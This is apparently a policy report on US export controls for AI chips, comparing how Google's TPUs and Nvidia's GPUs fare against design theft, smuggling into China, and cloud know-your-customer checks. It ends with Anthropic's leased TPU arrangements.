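Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia can sell H200s in China only if it certifies that the order will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for users in the United States. The wording does not limit those chips to Nvidia's own, so if TSMC were short of capacity, BIS could refuse an Nvidia sale because it would delay TPUs for an American data centre. Nvidia would find it hard to certify that its order would not delay TPUs, since it doesn't know what Google has ordered from TSMC.

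Shared suppliers make a regulator's job easier. TSMC's production records cover both companies' chips, so using them is simpler than gathering the same information from each designer. A restriction on manufacturing or memory also reaches every designer, including any founded later. BIS already restricts memory this way. The category that covers AI chips also covers HBM sold separately, under 3A090.c, if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. A Chinese company that wants to build its own version of a TPU therefore has trouble buying the memory for it.

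Controlling the supply chain thus gave more leverage than controlling either designer, and the United States and its allies controlled it before TPUs became important.

### When the design leaves and the chip does not

Google's TPU is a second mature chip design that others can steal or copy. BIS controls exports of chip designs as well as hardware. Category 3E001 covers the technology for developing and producing 3A090 chips, so Google would need a licence to send TPU specifications to China.

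The control is weaker inside the United States. American law can treat showing restricted technology to a foreign citizen there as a "deemed export". But in the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted deemed exports from the licence requirement for advanced chips, so Google and Nvidia could continue to employ foreign engineers on their chip designs without a licence for each one. Under a stricter rule, both companies would have lost many skilled people. Without one, the main protections for the designs are the companies' own security and trade secret law.

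Linwei Ding's theft of TPU documents showed that Google's custody of its TPUs did not protect information about them from an employee with access. According to the indictment, Ding spent about a year copying text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. No chip left a data centre, so customs checks could not have caught the theft. Ding also took material about the GPU machines in Google's data centres, so the weakness was not specific to TPUs.

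Chip designers can copy the general idea of the TPU without stealing anything, because Google has described its grid of multipliers in published papers since 2017. Huawei's Ascend chips also rely on a large unit for multiplying matrices. Zhonghao Xinying, a Hangzhou company whose founder used to work on chips at Google, sells what it calls a general-purpose TPU. Export controls can do little about engineers who take their experience, but no documents, to a new employer.

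The company says its chip is one and a half times as fast as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. The A100's TPP is about 5,000, so if the comparison refers to peak speed, the Chinese chip's TPP would be around 7,500. That is close to the TPP of Google's TPU v5p, about half that of Nvidia's H100 and about a fifth of that of Google's Ironwood. The chip would be fast enough for useful work, and a developer could make up part of the difference by using more chips, though that would take more electricity and networking.

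How many such chips a Chinese company can obtain depends on who will manufacture them. Since early 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required TSMC and other contract manufacturers to presume that an advanced processor belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, even if the customer says otherwise. A manufacturer can overcome this presumption in three ways. An approved or authorised designer can attest that the chip's performance is below the thresholds, but a company with a Chinese parent cannot be an authorised designer. The manufacturer can package the chip itself outside China and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging company can attest to the same thing. For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises in 2027 and again in 2029.

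A copy of TPU v4 would fit under that limit, since the original has about 22 billion transistors. Its performance density would still place it in 3A090.a, so the manufacturer would need a licence to ship it to China, but could not tell this from the transistor count. A copy of an H100, which has about 80 billion transistors, would exceed the limit. The rule is therefore better at stopping copies of recent chips than copies of older TPUs, which reach a high speed with comparatively few transistors.

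A Chinese designer could also use a domestic factory. TSMC made TPU v4 with its 7-nanometre process, and SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, has produced chips of roughly that class without ASML's most advanced machines. Stolen or imitated designs are therefore most useful to China for the generations it can already manufacture. Even with a complete set of drawings for Ironwood or its successors, a Chinese company would lack both a factory that could make the chips in large numbers and enough HBM to go with them.

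## 2023 to 2025: the smuggling record names Nvidia chips and no TPUs

US export controls cover both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Between 2023 and 2025, smugglers moved billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China, but TPUs do not appear in any of the main studies or prosecutions.

Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, foresaw much of this. They thought only hundreds of controlled chips would reach China in 2023, but described two ways the trade could grow. Shell companies in several countries could each place small orders with Nvidia's distributors, or a smuggler could set up a real cloud company as a front, order in bulk and send many of the chips on to China. They expected the first method to move about 1,500 chips in 2025 and the second about 14,000. They left TPUs out of both scenarios because Google didn't sell them, which made the risk of smuggling low. They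 also thought export controls would be harder to enforce if many companies supplied leading AI chips.

The overall forecast for 2025 was 5,500 smuggled chips, with an upper limit of 200,000, assuming that Chinese buyers made a serious effort and the United States took no new countermeasures. Later estimates are much higher.

### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, a third of China's, and roughly what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's median is 280,000 chips, about 50 times what Grunewald and Aird had forecast. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely.

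Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of chip smuggling, one of chips leaving the legal supply chain and one of chips on sale in China. The two should roughly match, because a smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a buyer.

To estimate how many chips were smuggled into China, Epoch AI collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. It found 12 cases involving about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, all made by Nvidia. It lowered the counts for the two largest cases, since many of those chips may never have reached China, and cut the total by about a fifth to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It then divided the result by around 25 per cent, the share of smuggling it thinks journalists and investigators detect.

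Using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the two largest cases lowers the total to about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives 152,000, and dividing the result by 0.25 gives about 610,000. The median in Epoch AI's full simulation is somewhat lower, at 530,000.

The detection rate affects the result most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on the rates it uses for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch one smuggler can often trace that person's earlier shipments. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text, but a note puts the upper end at 60 per cent. In the arithmetic above, a rate of 10 per cent would give 1.5 million H100e and a rate of 80 per cent would give 190,000.

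Epoch AI estimated how many chips were on sale in China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 sellers in July 2024, and the *New York Times* counted nearly 100 a month later. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added about a fifth for chips that Chinese companies bring in without using these sellers. The estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is so wide because little is known about how many chips each seller sells.

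Two other groups have made similar estimates. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered this data unreliable. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adopted the CNAS figure for 2024 and added an estimate for 2025.

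| Median estimate (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about which chips were smuggled. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100, while Epoch AI's conversion allows for the older, slower A100s among them. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed about half the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is worth about 2.5 H100e.

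The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI's count of sellers follows the CNAS method, and all three rely on many of the same news reports. One new case can also change them a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until March 2026, when prosecutors announced a large case that raised it by 30 per cent.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade and found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the pattern as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An exporter who mislabels servers in Malaysia has no need to do so in China, where importing them is not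 a crime. In June 2026, for example, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The paperwork described them as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). However, trade records can also differ for innocent reasons, and the import figures cover servers regardless of who made the chips inside.

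### How the chips left legal supply

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

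The defendants also allegedly prepared for inspections with dummy servers, which were non-working copies of machines already in China. The dummies were in the buyer's warehouse when Super Micro's compliance staff audited it in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

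The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. The indictment lists Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 among the restricted chips (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, but its simulation allows for the possibility that only half went to China.

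The second-largest case is Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e. The evidence that they went to China is much weaker than in the Super Micro case. It consists of news reports about the shortfall and the company's links to China, so Epoch AI's simulation allows for any number from zero to 50,000 having gone there. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

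The other ten cases total only about 28,000 H100e, and most involve brokers and small trading companies. One broker, who called himself William, arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation. Singapore's authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. CNAS found that sellers used simple methods to avoid detection, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. Semafor reported that a Chinese student earned $600 for carrying six chips through Singapore customs.

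C4ADS found more small shipments in trade and procurement records. Between 2023 and 2025, 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers.

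Some diversion starts with a company in the United States. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small technology company in California. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipments through other countries to send China more than $300 million of servers with American GPUs, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). In November, CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some of those companies had then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, as summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

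### How many TPUs might have been among them

Epoch AI's smuggling cases cover 282,000 H100e of compute, none of it from TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI compute worldwide by the end of 2025, and that TPUs made up almost 4 million of it. If smugglers had taken chips in proportion to the world's stock, TPUs would have made up nearly a fifth of the compute in those cases, or roughly 50,000 H100e, equivalent to more than 300 racks of TPU v7s.

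On its own, the absence of TPUs is weak statistical evidence that they are safer, because there are few large cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 per cent of the total. If each case had a one-in-five chance of involving TPUs, there would be a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that neither of these two did, and about a 7 per cent chance that none of the 12 cases did.

In all the known cases, the smuggled chips passed through middlemen such as server makers' customers, neoclouds, trading companies and brokers. TPUs never reached companies like these before 2026, so the fair comparison is with the Nvidia chips that hyperscalers keep in their own data centres, not with Nvidia chips in general.

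Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, which comes to about 14 million H100 equivalents. Excluding Google's TPUs, they hold about 10 million, most of it Nvidia hardware.

| Chips at the end of 2025 | Stock (H100e) | Diverted H100e expected in proportion to stock | Diverted H100e in Epoch AI's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs | 4 million | Roughly 50,000 | 0 |
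| Hyperscalers' other chips, mostly Nvidia | 10 million | Roughly 140,000 | 0 |
| Everyone else's chips | 6 million | Roughly 80,000 | 282,000 |

None of the 12 cases concerns chips taken from a hyperscaler's data centre, although hyperscalers owned more than twice as much Nvidia compute as Google had in TPUs. If being made by Nvidia were enough to make a chip likely to be smuggled, some of these chips should have been smuggled too. Who holds the chips is a better explanation than who makes them, because a company that runs its own large data centres has little reason to sell its chips to a smuggler.

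But custody can't be the whole explanation, because AMD sells GPUs to other companies, as Nvidia does, and Epoch AI's cases include no AMD chips either. AMD has a much smaller share of the market, so there were fewer chips to divert, but demand probably matters as well. CNAS attributes the demand for smuggled American chips to their performance, their larger supply and their more mature software, compared with what Chinese developers can buy legally. Nvidia is strong on all three. The *Financial Times* found in 2025 that the B200 was both the most sought-after smuggled chip and the easiest to find.

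Even if Google had sold TPUs freely in these years, smugglers would probably have moved fewer of them than of Nvidia's chips, because smuggled TPUs would have had few buyers. How many fewer is unknown, since no TPUs were on the market. Low demand is also a less dependable safeguard than Google keeping possession of the chips. Demand would grow if TPUs became easier to program, and a state that wanted them for its own use could seek them even if there were few other buyers.

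Investigators may also have missed TPUs because they were looking for Nvidia's chips. Grunewald and Aird's scenarios cover only Nvidia GPUs, and C4ADS counted only Nvidia chips that the records mention explicitly. ChinaTalk says that TPUs are "nonexistent on Chinese soil", but it infers this from the fact that such chips are usually tied to their makers' own data centres, rather than from a search for them. The Malaysian trade figures don't identify the chips, so they can't show whether any were TPUs.

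This bias could have hidden a few TPUs, perhaps stolen between the factory and a data centre. It is much less likely to have hidden hundreds of racks, because Google was the only customer and would have noticed them missing. The newer cases, up to the CBS investigation of November 2026, also concern GPUs.

The record provides little evidence about TPUs held by other companies, because Google still operated nearly all TPUs when the record ended. For Nvidia's chips, the risk depended heavily on who had them. The 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's cases equal about 5 per cent of all the compute owned by companies other than the hyperscalers. A TPU that Google sells to another hyperscaler should be about as safe as the Nvidia chips already there. One that goes to a little-known neocloud would face the same risks as Megaspeed's GPUs, reduced only by the smaller demand for TPUs.

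## 2023 to mid-2026: checking who rents chips, and who buys them

Chinese customers can still use chips in an American data centre remotely, so governments also need to know who the users are. Supporters of TPUs say this is easier to check when the chips are rented, because a cloud company deals with its customers for as long as they use its chips, while a chip seller may have little contact with a buyer after delivery.

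### A banking rule for cloud companies

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. American banks must identify their clients and the owners of client companies, watch for suspicious activity and report it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

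A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned Chinese customers from using export-controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because they expected it to take business from American companies and encourage China to find other suppliers. They preferred to keep these customers on American clouds, where the provider can measure how much computing they use and cut them off, whereas an exporter can do neither once a chip has left the country.

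The scheme would cover only the largest customers, with a threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identities of beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. It would check these against government registries and lists of restricted companies. Warning signs would include unexplained funding, large data transfers to a country of concern, and requests for far more compute than today's best models need.

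At the end of October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined that order with an earlier one about hackers who rent American servers. The proposed rule was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme, since American providers would have had to verify all their foreign customers, including small ones, and make their foreign resellers do the same.

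Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty would have applied when a provider was aware of a high probability that a transaction could lead to such training. A provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not learning the facts.

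Commerce had asked for comments on identity checks in 2021. Respondents said that cloud companies collected no standard set of information but normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Some doubted that any check would stop capable attackers. Others warned of high costs and lost foreign business. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

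The rule stalled. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, and that March AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In 2026 ChinaTalk was still urging Commerce to implement it. In November 2026 BIS instead introduced a licence requirement that depends on where a data centre's customers or their ultimate parents have their headquarters, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, American cloud companies largely decided for themselves how thoroughly to check their customers.

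### What a cloud operator sees

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined how much a cloud provider can learn about a customer's work without reading its code or data. They interviewed commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of companies including Google Cloud, Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave.

| Information | What it can show | Whether a customer can disguise it |
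|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Who claims to be renting the chips | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The largest computation the customer could have run | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working on one job, and what kind | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | A closer estimate of the work done | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
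| Code, data and model | What the customer is building | The provider does not normally see it |

Providers already collect everything in the first three rows, and some collect the fourth. The most reliable information comes from billing, because a customer cannot use chips for longer than the provider has made them available. From the bill, a provider can estimate the amount of computation:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use × share of peak speed achieved

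If the provider assumes the chips ran at full speed throughout, the result is an upper limit on the customer's computation. The customer may have used that computation to train one large model or several small ones, or to run a model it had already trained.

Cluster size, network traffic and timing help distinguish training a model from running a chatbot. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks. The chips exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet. A chatbot service constantly receives questions from outside and sends back answers. Regular exchanges with machines elsewhere may mean that the customer is running part of the job with another provider.

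Software can do some of this sorting. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, that could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They caution that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. A 5 per cent error rate could also be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

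A customer could make a training run harder to detect by using unusual number formats, creating misleading traffic or leaving chips partly idle. These tricks waste computing time, which is expensive when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. A company might decide the disguise was not worth the money, but a government with no other source of chips might pay for it.

### What stays hidden

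Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data except to keep the service working or when the law compels them. A provider can recognise a large training run, but may therefore not know whether the model is meant for translating documents or planning cyberattacks. It can ask the customer, but has few ways to check the answer.

Some chips now support confidential computing, which protects a customer's work even from the company that operates the hardware. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology will let customers prove selected facts, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else. This use was still at the research stage in 2024.

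A provider can also have a complete customer file and still not know who is using its chips. A front company can have genuine registration papers, a real director and a working bank account. Finding out who is behind it may require the kind of investigation that banks commission for high-risk clients. If the customer is a reseller, the provider may know nothing about the people using the reseller's account.

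Banking also gives reason to be cautious about what a KYC law can achieve. Egan and Heim report that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports then rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers adapted too, for example by splitting large transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit. Shell companies remained a problem decades later, although by 2022 American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on preventing financial crime.

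Before accepting an order, a chip seller can run the same identity checks as a cloud company. It also knows how many chips the buyer wants and where to send them. After delivery, it learns only what the buyer tells it, perhaps in a repair request or another order, and what any inspection reveals. It has no record of how long the chips run or how the buyer connects them. Location verification could confirm where a sold chip is, but not who is using it.

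### One training run, two sources of chips

Suppose a Chinese military laboratory wants to train a model using 10^26 operations, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report. It has 90 days and sets up a company in Singapore to hide its involvement. If the chips average 34 per cent of their peak speed, as Heim and colleagues assume, the laboratory would need about 16,000 TPU v7s or 38,000 H100s, using 16-bit numbers. Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 H100s, which is more than the chip's advertised speed implies.

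To rent TPUs, the company has to approach Google. Google's sales staff could notice that an unknown company is asking for about 250 racks, which very few customers need. They could ask who owns the company and where its money comes from, and the bank handling the payments might ask the same questions. A well-prepared front company could still pass both checks.

Once training starts, Google's monitoring systems could detect thousands of chips working steadily on one job. If the company had said it would run a customer-service chatbot, the lack of outside traffic would be suspicious. If Google then stopped the job after ten days, the laboratory would have had only a ninth of the computation it needed. If nobody noticed until the end, the laboratory could download the finished model and Google could not get it back, though Google could still prevent the laboratory from using the TPUs to train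 another.

If the company bought GPUs, it would need 38,000 H100s, and a single order of that size would draw the attention of the server maker and Nvidia. It could instead split the order among several front companies and distributors, so that each seller saw only an ordinary purchase. Exporters would have to check who ultimately owned each buyer, and customs officers could compare the paperwork with the shipment.

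After delivery, the building's owner and the electricity supplier might notice a new load of nearly 50 megawatts, but neither could tell from this what the chips were computing. If the laboratory moved the servers to its own site in China, no American company would see the training run. Even if Nvidia later discovered the fraud, the laboratory could keep training new models.

Renting therefore gives the supplier more opportunities to detect a disguised customer, and a way to limit the damage. But Google has most of those opportunities, and if it does not look carefully, or does not want to lose the business, hardly anyone else could notice. Many companies handle purchased GPUs, though each may see too little to recognise the scheme.

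### How much of this is special to TPUs

The laboratory could also have rented its 38,000 H100s from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which can monitor and disconnect GPU customers in the same way. So the advantage in verifying TPU users comes mostly from supplying chips through the cloud, whether they are TPUs or GPUs.

TPUs had one advantage over GPUs while Google was their only operator, because a customer could not split a training run across several TPU providers. Someone renting GPUs can divide the work among many companies and stay below the reporting threshold at each. Heim and colleagues think a high threshold would make this impractical, since the next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, splitting a run of 10^27 would require more than ten providers, but a run of 1.5 × 10^26 would require only two.

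Competing cloud companies would have to share information to catch a customer that divided its work among them, and American antitrust law may restrict such sharing. A TPU customer could divide its work only among accounts at Google, which Heim and colleagues consider relatively easy for a single provider to detect. The customer could still do part of the training on another company's GPUs, but it would need software that worked well on both kinds of chip.

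Google's being an American operator also mattered, because the rule proposed in 2024 would have required it to verify foreign customers who rented TPUs, though not American ones. The rule would not have covered a foreign neocloud with its own Nvidia chips unless it was reselling an American provider's service. Both advantages weaken once other companies operate TPUs.

### Google's Chinese customers

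In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both American companies confirmed this, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military.

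The report was about access to models. A Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), describes the service as access to the American companies' most powerful models and does not mention chip rental. A customer who sends questions to Gemini uses Google's chips only indirectly, and cannot load its own model onto them or choose what they compute. The report is therefore not evidence that Google rented TPUs to the Chinese companies' subsidiaries, although American law did not generally prevent this.

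The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that the sales were legal because export controls applied to particular entities and places, and Singapore was not restricted. The firms' inclusion on the 1260H list did not make the sales illegal.

Google replied that its AI products were available in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that prohibit distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). It also acknowledged that restrictions based on location alone are easy to get around. OpenAI said it had cut off users linked to Alibaba the month before because it suspected them of distillation, and had informed the US government. Otherwise it served Chinese-owned companies in places where it could monitor their use. Anthropic excluded Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, a stricter policy that it admitted was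 difficult to enforce.

Google already knew, without better identity checks, that these customers belonged to Chinese groups. It confirmed the sales and considered them acceptable. KYC checks can identify a customer for a company or a government, but someone still has to decide which customers to refuse.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much American cloud capacity Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

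ChinaTalk itself estimates that in 2026 Chinese companies can remotely use a total of about 1.03 million H100e outside China (the median, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million). The median is more than a third of the 2.8 million H100e it estimates is available to China in total, and more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips.

The newsletter ChinaTalk added up ranges for known and reported projects, then included an allowance for undiscovered ones. Clusters in Southeast Asia make up the largest part. The most important uncertainty is the size of one in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk also included Tencent and Alibaba projects in the region and smaller amounts in American, European and other Asian data centres. It considers rentals from neoclouds the least understood part of the market. The estimate has no separate figure for the TPUs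 that Chinese companies use.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too optimistic from the American point of view. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same cluster, so it matters little if the engineers are in another country. A reader of the newsletter pointed out that Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

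These numbers weaken the case for judging TPUs mainly by whether they stay out of China. If ChinaTalk is roughly right, Chinese developers get more computing power from chips located abroad than from chips smuggled into China, and a cloud company's choice of customers matters more than how it physically secures its chips.

### Privacy and rivalry

Customers have more to fear from governments when their provider has to report more. Foreign customers have particular reason to worry about American clouds. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Europe's highest court has also struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy.

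Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would affect only a few large companies and would rely mainly on chip-hours and other records that providers already keep. Heim and colleagues add that a provider could keep these records to itself unless it had good reason to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, the provider could report to the customer's own government, which would pass agreed information on to Washington. This answer is reasonable for billing data but weaker for detailed monitoring of chips and networks, which can reveal something about the work itself. The 2024 proposal to check every foreign customer was also much harder to defend this way.

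Cloud companies have commercial objections too. Checks cost money, which burdens small providers more than Google or Microsoft, and customers who dislike the checks can move to a foreign cloud. A high threshold would exempt most small providers. Preventing customers from leaving is harder and would need similar rules in other countries. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could restrict chip exports to countries that refuse to adopt such rules, but acknowledge that this might damage the American chip industry.

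Google has a further conflict of interest because it would be checking companies that compete with its own AI business. Anthropic, for example, rents TPUs, and its models compete with Gemini. From Anthropic's use of the chips, Google could learn when a large training run began and how much compute it took, and so guess when a new model might appear. A KYC scheme could also require Anthropic to tell Google what the run was for.

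Google already has the billing information, and its rivals have accepted this in return for the chips, which partly answers the objection. The law could limit the additional risk by keeping KYC staff separate from Google DeepMind and by having customers send sensitive descriptions directly to a regulator. Google would then report only the chip-hours needed to check those descriptions. These measures would protect rivals' secrets, but Google could still treat rivals unfairly, for instance by delaying their approval. A regulator would have to set deadlines and hear appeals.

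Google might also be too lenient with large customers, since they bring in a lot of revenue. Heim and colleagues think the danger is greatest when the cloud provider and the AI developer have close financial ties or are the same company, because both gain from hiding a violation. When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, no outside cloud company can check its reports against the chip-hours used. For such cases, Heim and colleagues propose whistleblower protection, direct inspections by the regulator, and possibly licences that a provider could lose for false reporting.

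## October 2025 to late 2026: TPUs move into other companies' data centres

Until late 2025, developers could use data-centre TPUs only by renting them in Google's own buildings. This changed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million TPUs, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It expected the deal to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026.

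Anthropic presented this as an expansion of its use of Google Cloud, which suggested it would rent more chips. A month later, Patel, Xie and Nishball reported in *TPUv7* that Anthropic would rent only about 600,000 of the chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, would sell Anthropic the other 400,000 as finished racks. The neocloud Fluidstack would install and maintain them in data centres that Google did not own.

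In April 2026 Anthropic contracted for several more gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Google Cloud (2026) said some would come through its cloud and some as TPUs supplied through Broadcom. Broadcom said in a securities filing that its part was about 3.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.

In its filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had committed $161.2 billion to equipment leases with Broadcom and at least $114.5 billion to Google Cloud, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). An amended filing raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

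So Anthropic has committed more money to TPUs that it leases through Broadcom than to everything it will buy from Google Cloud. The difference in the number of chips is probably larger, because a cloud price also covers the building, electricity and staff. Parekh also notes that Anthropic did not disclose how much of its Google Cloud spending is for TPUs.

### The companies between Google and Anthropic

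When Anthropic rents a TPU from Google Cloud, it deals with one company. A leased TPU involves several more. For the first gigawatt, the arrangement works roughly like this:

1. Broadcom supplies racks of TPUs built to Google's design.
2. A special-purpose vehicle, which is a company set up only to hold these assets, buys the racks with borrowed money. It owes about $35 billion, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.
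3. The vehicle leases the TPUs to Anthropic.
4. Another company runs them for Anthropic in a dedicated data centre.

The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the loans, and CRN reports that the first $35 billion closed in June 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists the reported sites as New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

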